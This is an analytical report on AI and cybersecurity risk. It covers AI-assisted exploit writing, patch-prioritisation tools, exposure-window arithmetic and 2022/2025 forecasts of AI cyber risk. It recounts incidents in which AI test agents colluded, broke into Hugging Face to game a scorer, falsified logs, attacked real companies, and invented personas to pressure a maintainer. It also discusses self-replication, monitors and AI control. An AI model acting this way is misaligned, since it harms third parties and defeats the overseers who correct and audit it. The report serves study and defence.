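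The campaign is mainly evidence that AI lets attackers make more attempts. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing tools, as Blaze Media notes, and what was new was how it combined them. Nobody knows how many of the thirty organisations the group would have broken into without Claude, so the uplift can't be measured from this case.

### What Mythos Preview can find

Anthropic makes stronger claims for Mythos Preview, which the law-firm blog Data Protection Report summarises. It says the model can find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and write working exploits (programs or methods that take advantage of a flaw) for them without human help. On one standard task, Anthropic's previous best model produced 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In wider tests on thousands of pieces of open-source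 software, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets. All these figures come from Anthropic itself.

Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to the model under Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it generally, so that they could repair important software first. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the public evidence for two separate skills, writing exploits for known flaws and finding new flaws. For exploit writing, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This supports Anthropic's claims, though some of the scores came from the developers.

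OpenAI has since reported further progress on one of those benchmarks, ExploitGym. GPT-6 Cyber, a security model it released to approved customers in November 2026, scored 48.5 percent, up from 32.1 percent for the company's previous model, according to BuzzArena's *OpenAI développe des IA qui exploitent des failles*. The benchmark's designers think only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws allow the required kind of attack, so 48.5 percent is closer to the highest possible score than it looks.

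The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April 2026 and by 262 percent in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

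The model was much less useful to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test because people and other AI tools had already audited it heavily. An old program on a hospital server has probably never been audited so thoroughly.

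Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improves on them more by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That improvement is less dramatic than the one Anthropic announced, but it could matter a lot in practice because people have to check every alarm.

### Deciding which flaw to fix first

Most organisations know of more flaws than they can fix at once, and three public tools help them choose which to prioritise. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains two of them.

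The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what access or help it requires, and how much damage it does. The score is not a probability, and its designers intend it to stay constant over time. They already assume an attacker who knows the target's weaknesses well, so easier access to expertise does not make the score wrong.

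But CVSS scores flaws one at a time. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies in Project Glasswing, both found that Mythos Preview could chain several low-severity flaws into a serious attack. A hospital that patches everything scored above 7 and postpones the rest is assuming that few attackers can chain the remaining flaws this way.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model trained on which flaws attackers exploited in the past, and those choices partly depended on how much work an exploit took. Attackers may have ignored a certain kind of flaw because an exploit would take an expert three weeks, and EPSS would then give similar flaws a low score. If AI reduces that to an afternoon, the scores will stay too low until enough attacks have occurred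 to correct them.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Because the catalogue records past attacks, it doesn't require an estimate of how hard an exploit is to write. But an organisation that waits for a listing before patching risks being attacked before the flaw is listed or before it has time to patch.

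The hospital would reasonably put a newly announced flaw in the routine queue if it had a severity of 6.5, an EPSS probability of 1 percent and no entry in CISA's catalogue. If an attacker's AI produces a working exploit overnight, none of these three indicators will have changed by the next morning.

### The exposure window

Suppose a software maker announces a flaw and releases a patch on the same day. Let Tₚ be the number of days until the hospital installs the patch, and Tₑ the number of days until attackers have a working exploit. The exposure window W is the difference:

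W = Tₚ − Tₑ

A negative window means that the patch is in place before attackers have a working exploit. In the table, the hospital initially needs 20 days to patch, and attackers need 30 days to develop an exploit.

| Case | Time to exploit | Time to patch | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits written by hand | 30 days | 20 days | −10 days |
| Exploits written with AI | 1 day | 20 days | 19 days |
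| The hospital patches twice as fast | 1 day | 10 days | 9 days |
| An exploit takes one hour | 1 hour | 20 days | Almost 20 days |
| Attackers had it 10 days before the announcement | −10 days | 20 days | 30 days |

The hospital patches at the same speed in both rows, but its ten-day margin in the first becomes 19 days of exposure in the second. Patching twice as fast would still leave it exposed for nine days. To regain the ten-day margin, it would have to install the patch nine days before the announcement.

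As the fourth row shows, once an exploit takes a day, faster AI can lengthen the window for a publicly announced flaw by at most one more day, even under runaway progress. The number of flaws can still grow, and so can the share that attackers discover before the software's maker does.

The number of patches matters because the windows overlap. If the hospital has to install 100 patches a year and each leaves a 19-day window, about five flaws are open to attack on an average day. If the number of patches rose by 262 percent, as the count of serious flaws did in May 2026, about 19 would be open, assuming the staff kept up their 20-day pace. Real figures should be lower, because attackers never write exploits for most flaws. But this is partly because exploits take effort to write, and AI reduces that effort.

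Published figures for how quickly attackers exploit flaws and how quickly organisations fix them cover different groups of flaws, and nobody publishes the window itself. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, reported that attackers took an average of five days in 2023 to exploit flaws that already had a patch, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) gave a median of 32 days for fixing flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as remote-login equipment. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of those flaws within the year.

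Subtracting one figure from the other gives a window of about 27 days, but this estimate is rough at best because it mixes a mean with a median. Both figures also predate the 2026 models. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), an Estonian paper on national defence, says that the time to exploit has fallen from months to days and sometimes hours. It states this as a premise and gives no measurement of its own at that point.

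Repairs now look like the slowest part of defence. Patch the Planet, a project by OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits, looks for flaws in open-source software and prepares patches. On 25 October 2026, about four months after its launch, it had 1,995 findings in 68 software projects, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). Of these findings, 1,316 still had no patch, and maintainers had accepted patches for fewer than a quarter (466). Many findings may be minor, but even accepted patches don't protect users until they install them.

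Users have reasons to hesitate before installing updates. In its own review of more than 130 accepted changes, Trail of Bits found 21 that had broken something else, although none had broken a security protection. If a hospital installs every update within a day, one could stop its appointment system. AI can write the patch, but someone still has to test how it affects the rest of the hospital's software.

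### Who gains, and when

The argument that attackers will benefit first rests on the same difficulty. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), by an expert group convened by the US National Academies, argues that AI can speed up attackers' work, such as looking for weaknesses and deceiving staff. Monitoring, checking alarms and installing patches are harder to speed up, because they require coordination between teams and care to avoid unintended damage.

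The group thinks AI could favour defenders over the longer term. Organisations could search for flaws, repair them and respond to intrusions continuously, instead of relying on occasional inspections. Paul England, a co-author, calls the short-term outlook "concerning" and the longer-term one "cautiously optimistic" in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. The group says the change depends on investment and coordination, and gives no date for it. It also finds no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities, so it might be hard to tell when defenders had gained the advantage.

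OpenAI seems to hold the opposite view of the near term. Its policy blueprint *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (21 October 2026) says that the world is in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a real but possibly temporary advantage. It calls on governments to require developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control, and to give defenders access to advanced AI.

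The two views conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's window depends on trusted defenders getting the strongest models before attackers do, while the National Academies group describes what happens as those abilities spread. The group accepts that restricting access may give defenders more time but doubts that the restrictions can last.

AISI's measurements suggest that defenders have about 4 to 7 months to patch before open-weight models catch up with the best closed models. That was the gap in cyber performance for the open-weight models it tested in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warns that this gap does not predict how soon open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview. Four months is enough for six 20-day rounds of patching, if the patches exist. But in roughly four months, fewer than a quarter of Patch the Planet's findings led to an accepted patch,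 which suggests that the head start is too short for software with few maintainers.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is more hopeful. In *The Defender's Window*, he describes asking a publicly available OpenAI model to check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them within about an hour. He argues that AI could eventually give defenders a lasting advantage by writing safer code from the start and by proving mathematically that programs have certain security properties. The website is a weak precedent for a hospital, since Brockman could approve every change himself and nobody's treatment depended on the site. His argument about new code is stronger, because preventing a flaw removes the need to patch it, but hospitals will still be running old code for many years.

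OpenAI also sells security tools, so it benefits if companies believe they must buy AI quickly. Some of the evidence for defensive gains comes from outside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the team that protects EU institutions reviewed 27 software projects with several AI models, and that the software's maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 potential issues they assessed. A low rate of false alarms saves defenders a great deal of work, but the review doesn't show how quickly anyone installed the fixes.

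Who counts as a defender is also in dispute. Data Protection Report raises the concern that Project Glasswing will concentrate the benefits among organisations that already have excellent security. OpenAI favours broader access, including tools for households and small businesses, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). But OpenAI also reserves its strongest security models for approved customers. Some researchers complain that even the defensive tier of its programme leaves them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Wider access would help a hospital more than it would help a large bank, which can hire experts anyway, but it would also make it easier for attackers to pass as customers.

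Governments have mostly stressed urgency. On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US (the Five Eyes) jointly warned business leaders in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that they expect the best models to exceed the industry's expectations within months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". If so, an annual risk assessment could be out of date for much of the year it covers. The agencies give no measurements, but AISI's doubling times are consistent with their warning.

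Others think the alarm is overdone. In *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, McKinney and Python (2026) argue that AI break-ins may feel new but that long-standing security practices already apply to them. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* notes that other outside experts have also said the new models are not a wholly novel threat. The Five Eyes agencies themselves recommend familiar measures such as faster patching and access controls.

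The sceptics are largely right about the remedies. Attackers broke into AISI's simulated networks through known kinds of weakness, and the missing update in the hospital example would be dangerous with or without AI. Their argument is weaker on timing. Advice to patch promptly is decades old, but a hospital that needs 20 days to test an update cannot cut that to one day just by following the advice more diligently. It also needs protection that works while the flaw is still open, such as its offline backup, which limits the loss however quickly the gang gets in.

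## The AI system as a source of threat in its own right

Gangs and spies who use AI still choose their own targets. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. An analyst who lists such an event as a risk scenario has to name its threat source, but none of NIST's four types (adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental) fits well.

### The attack on Hugging Face

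Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models could write exploits. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each in an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from doing dangerous cyber work.

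Many of the tasks probably had no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server. The unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed there.

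The most detailed account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

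Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted solutions to their tasks, which they thought Hugging Face might hold. METR, which studied the agents' messages and written reasoning, infers that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a forbidden shortcut to the right answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

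The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents had begun leaving each other notes during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal server, and investigators found that somebody or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the route and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

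Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face, then halted all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It has since extended automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI says would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

METR's investigation had unusual limits. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published version, and the investigators had six days at its offices to study about 1,300 very long transcripts. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their actions, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed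 the logs its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

### Break-ins during other tests

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had to break out of their environment, but Claude had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access.

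In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

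Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After a longer investigation, which also uncovered a fourth case from January 2026, it now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

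AISI had a similar case in the same month, although it had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of simulated attacks with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no resulting real-world harm.

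Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs. That is about 21 percent of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with about 3 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had disabled the developers' filters and accidentally made the task look impossible in some runs. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used.

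### Where an agent fits in a risk analysis

A US Senate subcommittee treated the agents as adversaries when it titled a September hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". METR's president testified there (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The Hugging Face agents would score high on NIST's adversary scales for capability, since they found unknown flaws and moved through a live system, and for targeting, since they chose one company and pursued it for days.

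The intent scale does not cover these agents. Even its lowest band describes someone who wants to disrupt or deface, whereas the agents were trying to get a good test score. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But an analyst who scored its intent at zero would badly underestimate the risk, because the company still lost control of its passwords and code.

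"Accident" describes the people involved better, since OpenAI set impossible tasks and Anthropic left a connection open, both unintentionally. But OpenAI's agents found a new route within about a day of the restart, and such threat shifting is typical of adversaries rather than accidents. The structural category does not help much either, because the agents' software was working too well rather than failing.

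It seems best to analyse such an agent as an adversary but replace the intent score with a measured rate of how often, in stated conditions, the agent exceeds what its operator allowed. Developers can already estimate this rate. OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and surrounding software of its public product could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

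Suppose the hospital has an agent that manages appointments and exceeds its authority once in 100,000 tasks. At 1,000 tasks a day, the hospital should expect three or four such events a year. Most might be trivial, but the hospital could estimate how many would involve patient records and what that would cost.

### Agents and human insiders

Of NIST's adversaries, a deployed AI agent most closely resembles the trusted employee who misuses legitimate access, because it also starts with access that somebody gave it. Companies have long guarded against insiders, but many of their methods depend on the insider having human limits.

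Every copy of a model shares its flaws, whereas a dishonest employee is only one person. Suppose two reviewers must approve each change to a system, and each misses a harmful change 10 percent of the time. Both will miss it 1 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes.

Agents can also act much faster than people. Three hours after the first message on OpenAI's main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A security team that reads its logs every morning might catch an employee who copies files over several weeks, but it would struggle to keep up with agents acting at that speed.

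An employer can check a new employee's references and criminal record. The nearest equivalent for a model is testing before release, and Anthropic's tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. After an incident, however, a model is easier to investigate than a person. Anthropic's researchers could rerun the same situation repeatedly with Mythos 5 and change one detail, which no employer can do with a suspect. They could also read the model's reasoning, but that can be misleading. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

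The threat of dismissal or prison deters many employees, but an agent that will shut down at the end of its task has little to lose. On OpenAI's board, some agents that expected to fail volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that others could learn from the results. Developers can use training to discourage bad behaviour, but training can also encourage it. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally rewarded agents for getting around limits, and that this behaviour had become more common during one of the research model's training runs.

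Human conspirators have to find one another and risk betrayal, but OpenAI's agents began cooperating within hours. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and it thinks they extended the habit to unapproved channels. The agents cooperated clumsily, sometimes overwriting each other's work or impersonating one another by mistake. Anthropic found no cooperation between agents in any of its four cases.

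### Agents that copy themselves

An employer can dismiss an insider, and OpenAI could shut down its research model, but an agent that had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control would be much harder to stop. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divided this ability into four parts: getting money and computing power, obtaining the model weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping the copy running.

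AISI tested five models on 20 groups of tasks. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

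AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. It cautioned that the tests were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Success rates on separate parts of the process also overstate the chance of completing all of it. For example, a model with a 60 percent chance at each of four independent parts would complete all four about 13 percent of the time.

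Those models are now well behind the best. Some of the component abilities have appeared outside simplified tests. In 2026, Mythos 5 registered accounts for itself on real services, and OpenAI's agents kept control of an internal server for more than a week. There is no comparable evidence that models intend to use these abilities to escape. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out in any of its first three cases, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment.

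### Two explanations

Many security professionals blame the developers' inadequate precautions. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, points to serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out. Anthropic's cases support this view most clearly, since a properly closed connection would have prevented all of them.

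AI safety researchers have mostly seen these incidents as a failure of *alignment*, the effort to make a model itself behave as its developer intends. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, giving a personal view in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. AISI's case supports this explanation better than the other two cases do. The agents had permission to use the internet, and some went beyond what they were allowed to do even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. A human tester with the same access would not normally invent people to deceive a stranger.

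OpenAI accepts both explanations. It concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to reconcile the two camps in a September 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish alignment from *AI control*, meaning measures outside the model that limit what it can do. They agree with the security professionals that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think old security practices are enough, because controls will have to improve as agents do. They would put additional money into control before alignment, which has already received most of the attention. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do.

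Narayanan and Kapoor also say that in earlier work they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity.

Their advice is sensible whichever explanation is right, because closing a connection stops a reckless agent and a confused one equally well. They are less convincing when they take comfort in rogue agents having been found while still bad at hiding and far from causing serious harm, because agents that hide well are less likely to be found. Anthropic's wider search is better evidence. After its first search missed the January case, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about.

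### If progress accelerates

There is some evidence that AI development has already accelerated. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in September, but METR reached a figure close to that in November. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the previous rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can check only part of METR's case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

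If poor security is the main problem, break-ins should become rarer once developers isolate their tests and stop them at the first alarm, even as models improve. But faster AI progress makes slow responses more dangerous. OpenAI's agents first left each other notes in May, and the company responded about ten weeks later, on 20 July. In ten weeks, models become about 1.5 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, but about five times as capable if it doubles every month, so controls built for the models that triggered the alarm might not contain their successors.

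If alignment is the main problem, better isolation will stop more attempts from succeeding, but agents will keep making them, and more capable agents may hide them better. Training could also spread unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's research model trained during the weeks when agents were using an improvised message board, and OpenAI thinks training reinforced this behaviour. Under runaway progress, such behaviour could spread through several generations of models, as undetected tampering could.

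Developers could test these predictions by counting attempted break-ins as well as successful ones. The fall from 80 to 30 percent in Anthropic's re-creation suggests that the tendency to misbehave can decline while ability grows. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the result doesn't show what they would do to a real target.

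## Forecasts of cyber risk on the way to a singularity

Researchers forecast AI-run attacks and rogue AI systems several years before the incidents of 2026. Two of these forecasts connect cyber risk directly to runaway AI development. Four academics at British universities published the first in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. The second came out in April 2025 with a scenario called AI 2027.

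### The 2022 "super-forecast"

Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2022), in *Super-forecasting the ‘technological singularity’ risks from artificial intelligence*, treat a singularity as seemingly inevitable and look for ways to limit the danger. They began by comparing the popularity of Google search terms. On a scale where 100 is peak popularity, "cybersecurity" scored 73 in February 2021, AI 61 and "cyber risk" only 3. They then reviewed the literature and tabulated five recent works, all of them qualitative reviews. They also listed data that could help an analyst quantify cyber risk, such as malware collections and vulnerability scanner reports.

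Their complaint that organisations have no strategy for collecting such data is fair. But they don't use the data to estimate how often anything happens, and search interest shows what people are curious about rather than what attackers do.

They derive fourteen forecasts from this material. Six are about AI helping defenders, for instance by managing home workers' devices after Covid-19 or spotting malicious bots. Four are about attackers using AI to study defensive systems, poison their training data and flood them with false alarms. In the other four, defences fail because researchers test on old data, companies run old algorithms, defenders share too little, and small firms can't afford the tools. Nearly all the forecasts concern ordinary machine learning, and none requires a self-improving system.

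"Superforecasting" already referred to the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran tournaments in which volunteers put probabilities on questions about world events and called the most accurate of them superforecasters. His method requires questions that someone else can settle later and probabilities that can be scored. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent for an event that happens scores 0.04, while a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.64.

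Radanliev and colleagues give no probabilities and no criteria for deciding whether a forecast came true. Their prediction about data poisoning would be confirmed whether there were one case or a million. An author's version of the paper is slightly easier to check because it says the rise of AI for running IT systems "will occur in 2021". The published text says "from 2021", which sets no end date after which the forecast could be judged wrong.

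Their table of "preventative solutions for rogue AI systems" has six entries:

- Combine new kinds of data to build more efficient algorithms for measuring risk in real time.
- Benchmark unexpected risks from AI that automates attacks.
- Forecast the likeliest path to more efficient AI.
- Check whether AI systems can adapt after a break-in.
- Design risk analytics that adapt themselves as conditions change.
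- Build tools against bias, and forecast catastrophes such as an AI attack during a global war.

The six entries are research aims, not tools a hospital could install. The accompanying text describes seven algorithms that only loosely match them. It also proposes teaching a defensive algorithm to write its own improved algorithms, but does not discuss how that could go wrong.

As validation, Radanliev and colleagues say their framework complies with Morpheus, NVIDIA's toolkit for AI in cybersecurity, and with a report by the think tank CEPS. This shows at most that the proposals fit existing advice. The paper reports no test of whether the algorithms would stop an attack.

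The paper's last and most unusual suggestion is that humanity could form coalitions with like-minded superintelligences, since superintelligences might disagree with one another just as two intelligent people can see the world in opposite ways. Systems from rival developers might have different aims, but copies of one model tend to share their flaws, and OpenAI's agents were cooperating with one another within hours. People would also have to identify which superintelligences were truly like-minded, and doing that reliably would require solving much of the alignment problem first.

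Two of the paper's principles hold up much better. The first is that designers should make systems that keep working when part of them is compromised, since nobody can secure every system. The hospital's offline backup follows this principle. The second is that a defence is never finished, because hostile AI keeps evolving, so defenders must repeat the whole assessment. Radanliev and colleagues do not say how often to repeat it, but the frequency depends on the doubling time.

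### The 2022 forecasts in 2026

Attackers did adopt AI, but mostly not in the way the paper describes. Radanliev and colleagues anticipated specialised programs that learn to fool machine-learning defences, whereas the GTG-1002 group used a general-purpose coding agent to run common security tools. They deserve some credit for taking seriously, in 2022, the possibility of rogue AI acting independently, though they don't describe anything like an agent that attacks an uninvolved party to improve its score on a test.

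The paper's forecast about small organisations is half right. AI tools have become much cheaper than predicted, and a small firm can now have a public model check its code in minutes, but it often lacks the staff to test and install the fixes. Attackers do share their tools, but defenders can get open-weight models just as easily.

It is harder to judge whether defences are failing overall. In November 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds told the White House that defences were "not keeping pace" with AI, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). The same report covers a series of outages at airlines, banks and Microsoft, which the country's top homeland security official blamed on ageing computers rather than attacks. A forecast that "cybersecurity will fail" does not specify which of these events would count as failure.

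### AI 2027's Security Forecast

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made a far more specific forecast in *AI 2027*. Their scenario runs from 2025 to the end of 2027, when AI systems automate AI research and produce superintelligence. They aimed to predict accurately, but 2027 was only the single year they considered most likely, and their median dates were later.

The security supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) follows a leading American company and its Chinese rival under invented names. It splits RAND's security levels into one scale for weights and another for research secrets, as RAND has since done. A company meets a weights level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from copying its newest model within two months. It meets a secrets level if it has the same chance of keeping that attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the month's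 ten most useful kilobytes.

Dean measures attacking ability by a "hacking horizon". An AI system with a horizon of five hours can complete half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five people five hours. His forecasts for the best internal systems and their owners are:

| Date | Weights level, US | Weights level, China | Secrets level, US | US staff with access to secrets (number compromised) | Hacking horizon, US |
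|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 (5) | 10 minutes |
| Dec 2025 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1,500 (10) | 50 minutes |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 (20) | 5 hours |
| Apr 2027 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 300 (3) | 24 hours |
| Aug 2027 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 200 (1) | 400 hours |
| Dec 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 (0) | 200,000 hours |

In the scenario, China steals the American company's best model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company tighten its security. Both countries then sabotage each other's research, and by December American attacks are slowing Chinese research by 40 percent, while Chinese attacks are slowing American research by 5 percent. Dean thought that in 2025 a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to steal important research secrets.

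The horizon column passes through all three test cases used here. The horizon doubles about every five months through 2026, every 1.8 months in early 2027, every month by that summer, and every two weeks by the end of 2027. After December 2026, a two-month security review would take longer than a doubling.

### How Dean reached his numbers

The early horizons come from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Dean extended past scores along an S-shaped curve and converted them into horizons using the fastest human team's time on each task. The longest of these times was 25 hours. He assumed that real problems take five times as much work, because competition organisers choose problems that have a solution. A perfect score therefore corresponds to a horizon of five hours rather than 25.

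The curve is not based on measurements after 2026. Dean assumed that hacking ability would grow in step with the scenario's speed-up of AI research, which reaches a factor of 1,000 by December 2027. The 200,000-hour figure therefore depends almost entirely on the runaway AI progress that the scenario already assumes, and is not independent evidence for it.

Dean based his security forecast partly on anonymous polls at two workshops. Of 27 participants in 2024, 78 percent agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030, and 56 percent doubted that a developer could reach SL5 within six months, even with a government budget of more than $100 billion. At the second workshop, ten participants gave a 41.5 percent chance that a computing cluster as large as OpenAI's planned Stargate would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate because his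 scenario assumes faster AI progress and a more involved government, and he forecast SL5 for the end of 2027.

That adjustment is reasonable for a forecast conditional on the scenario, but to get the real-world chance, a reader must multiply the forecast by the probability of the scenario. Giving a single figure can also hide a risk. The ten participants gave a 51 percent chance that a US project with 200 carefully chosen researchers would contain at least one spy or coerced person. If each researcher carries the same independent risk, a project of 100 would still have a 30 percent chance, which Dean's table omits by giving the number compromised as zero.

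### The record so far

Dean has forecast hacking ability well. He expected 80 percent on Cybench by December 2025, with ten attempts per task. Anthropic reported 76.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 35.9 percent for its model of February 2025. He expected 100 percent by December 2026. *Section 3* of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model, reports that both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had reached that score by April, on the first attempt and on a subset of 35 tasks.

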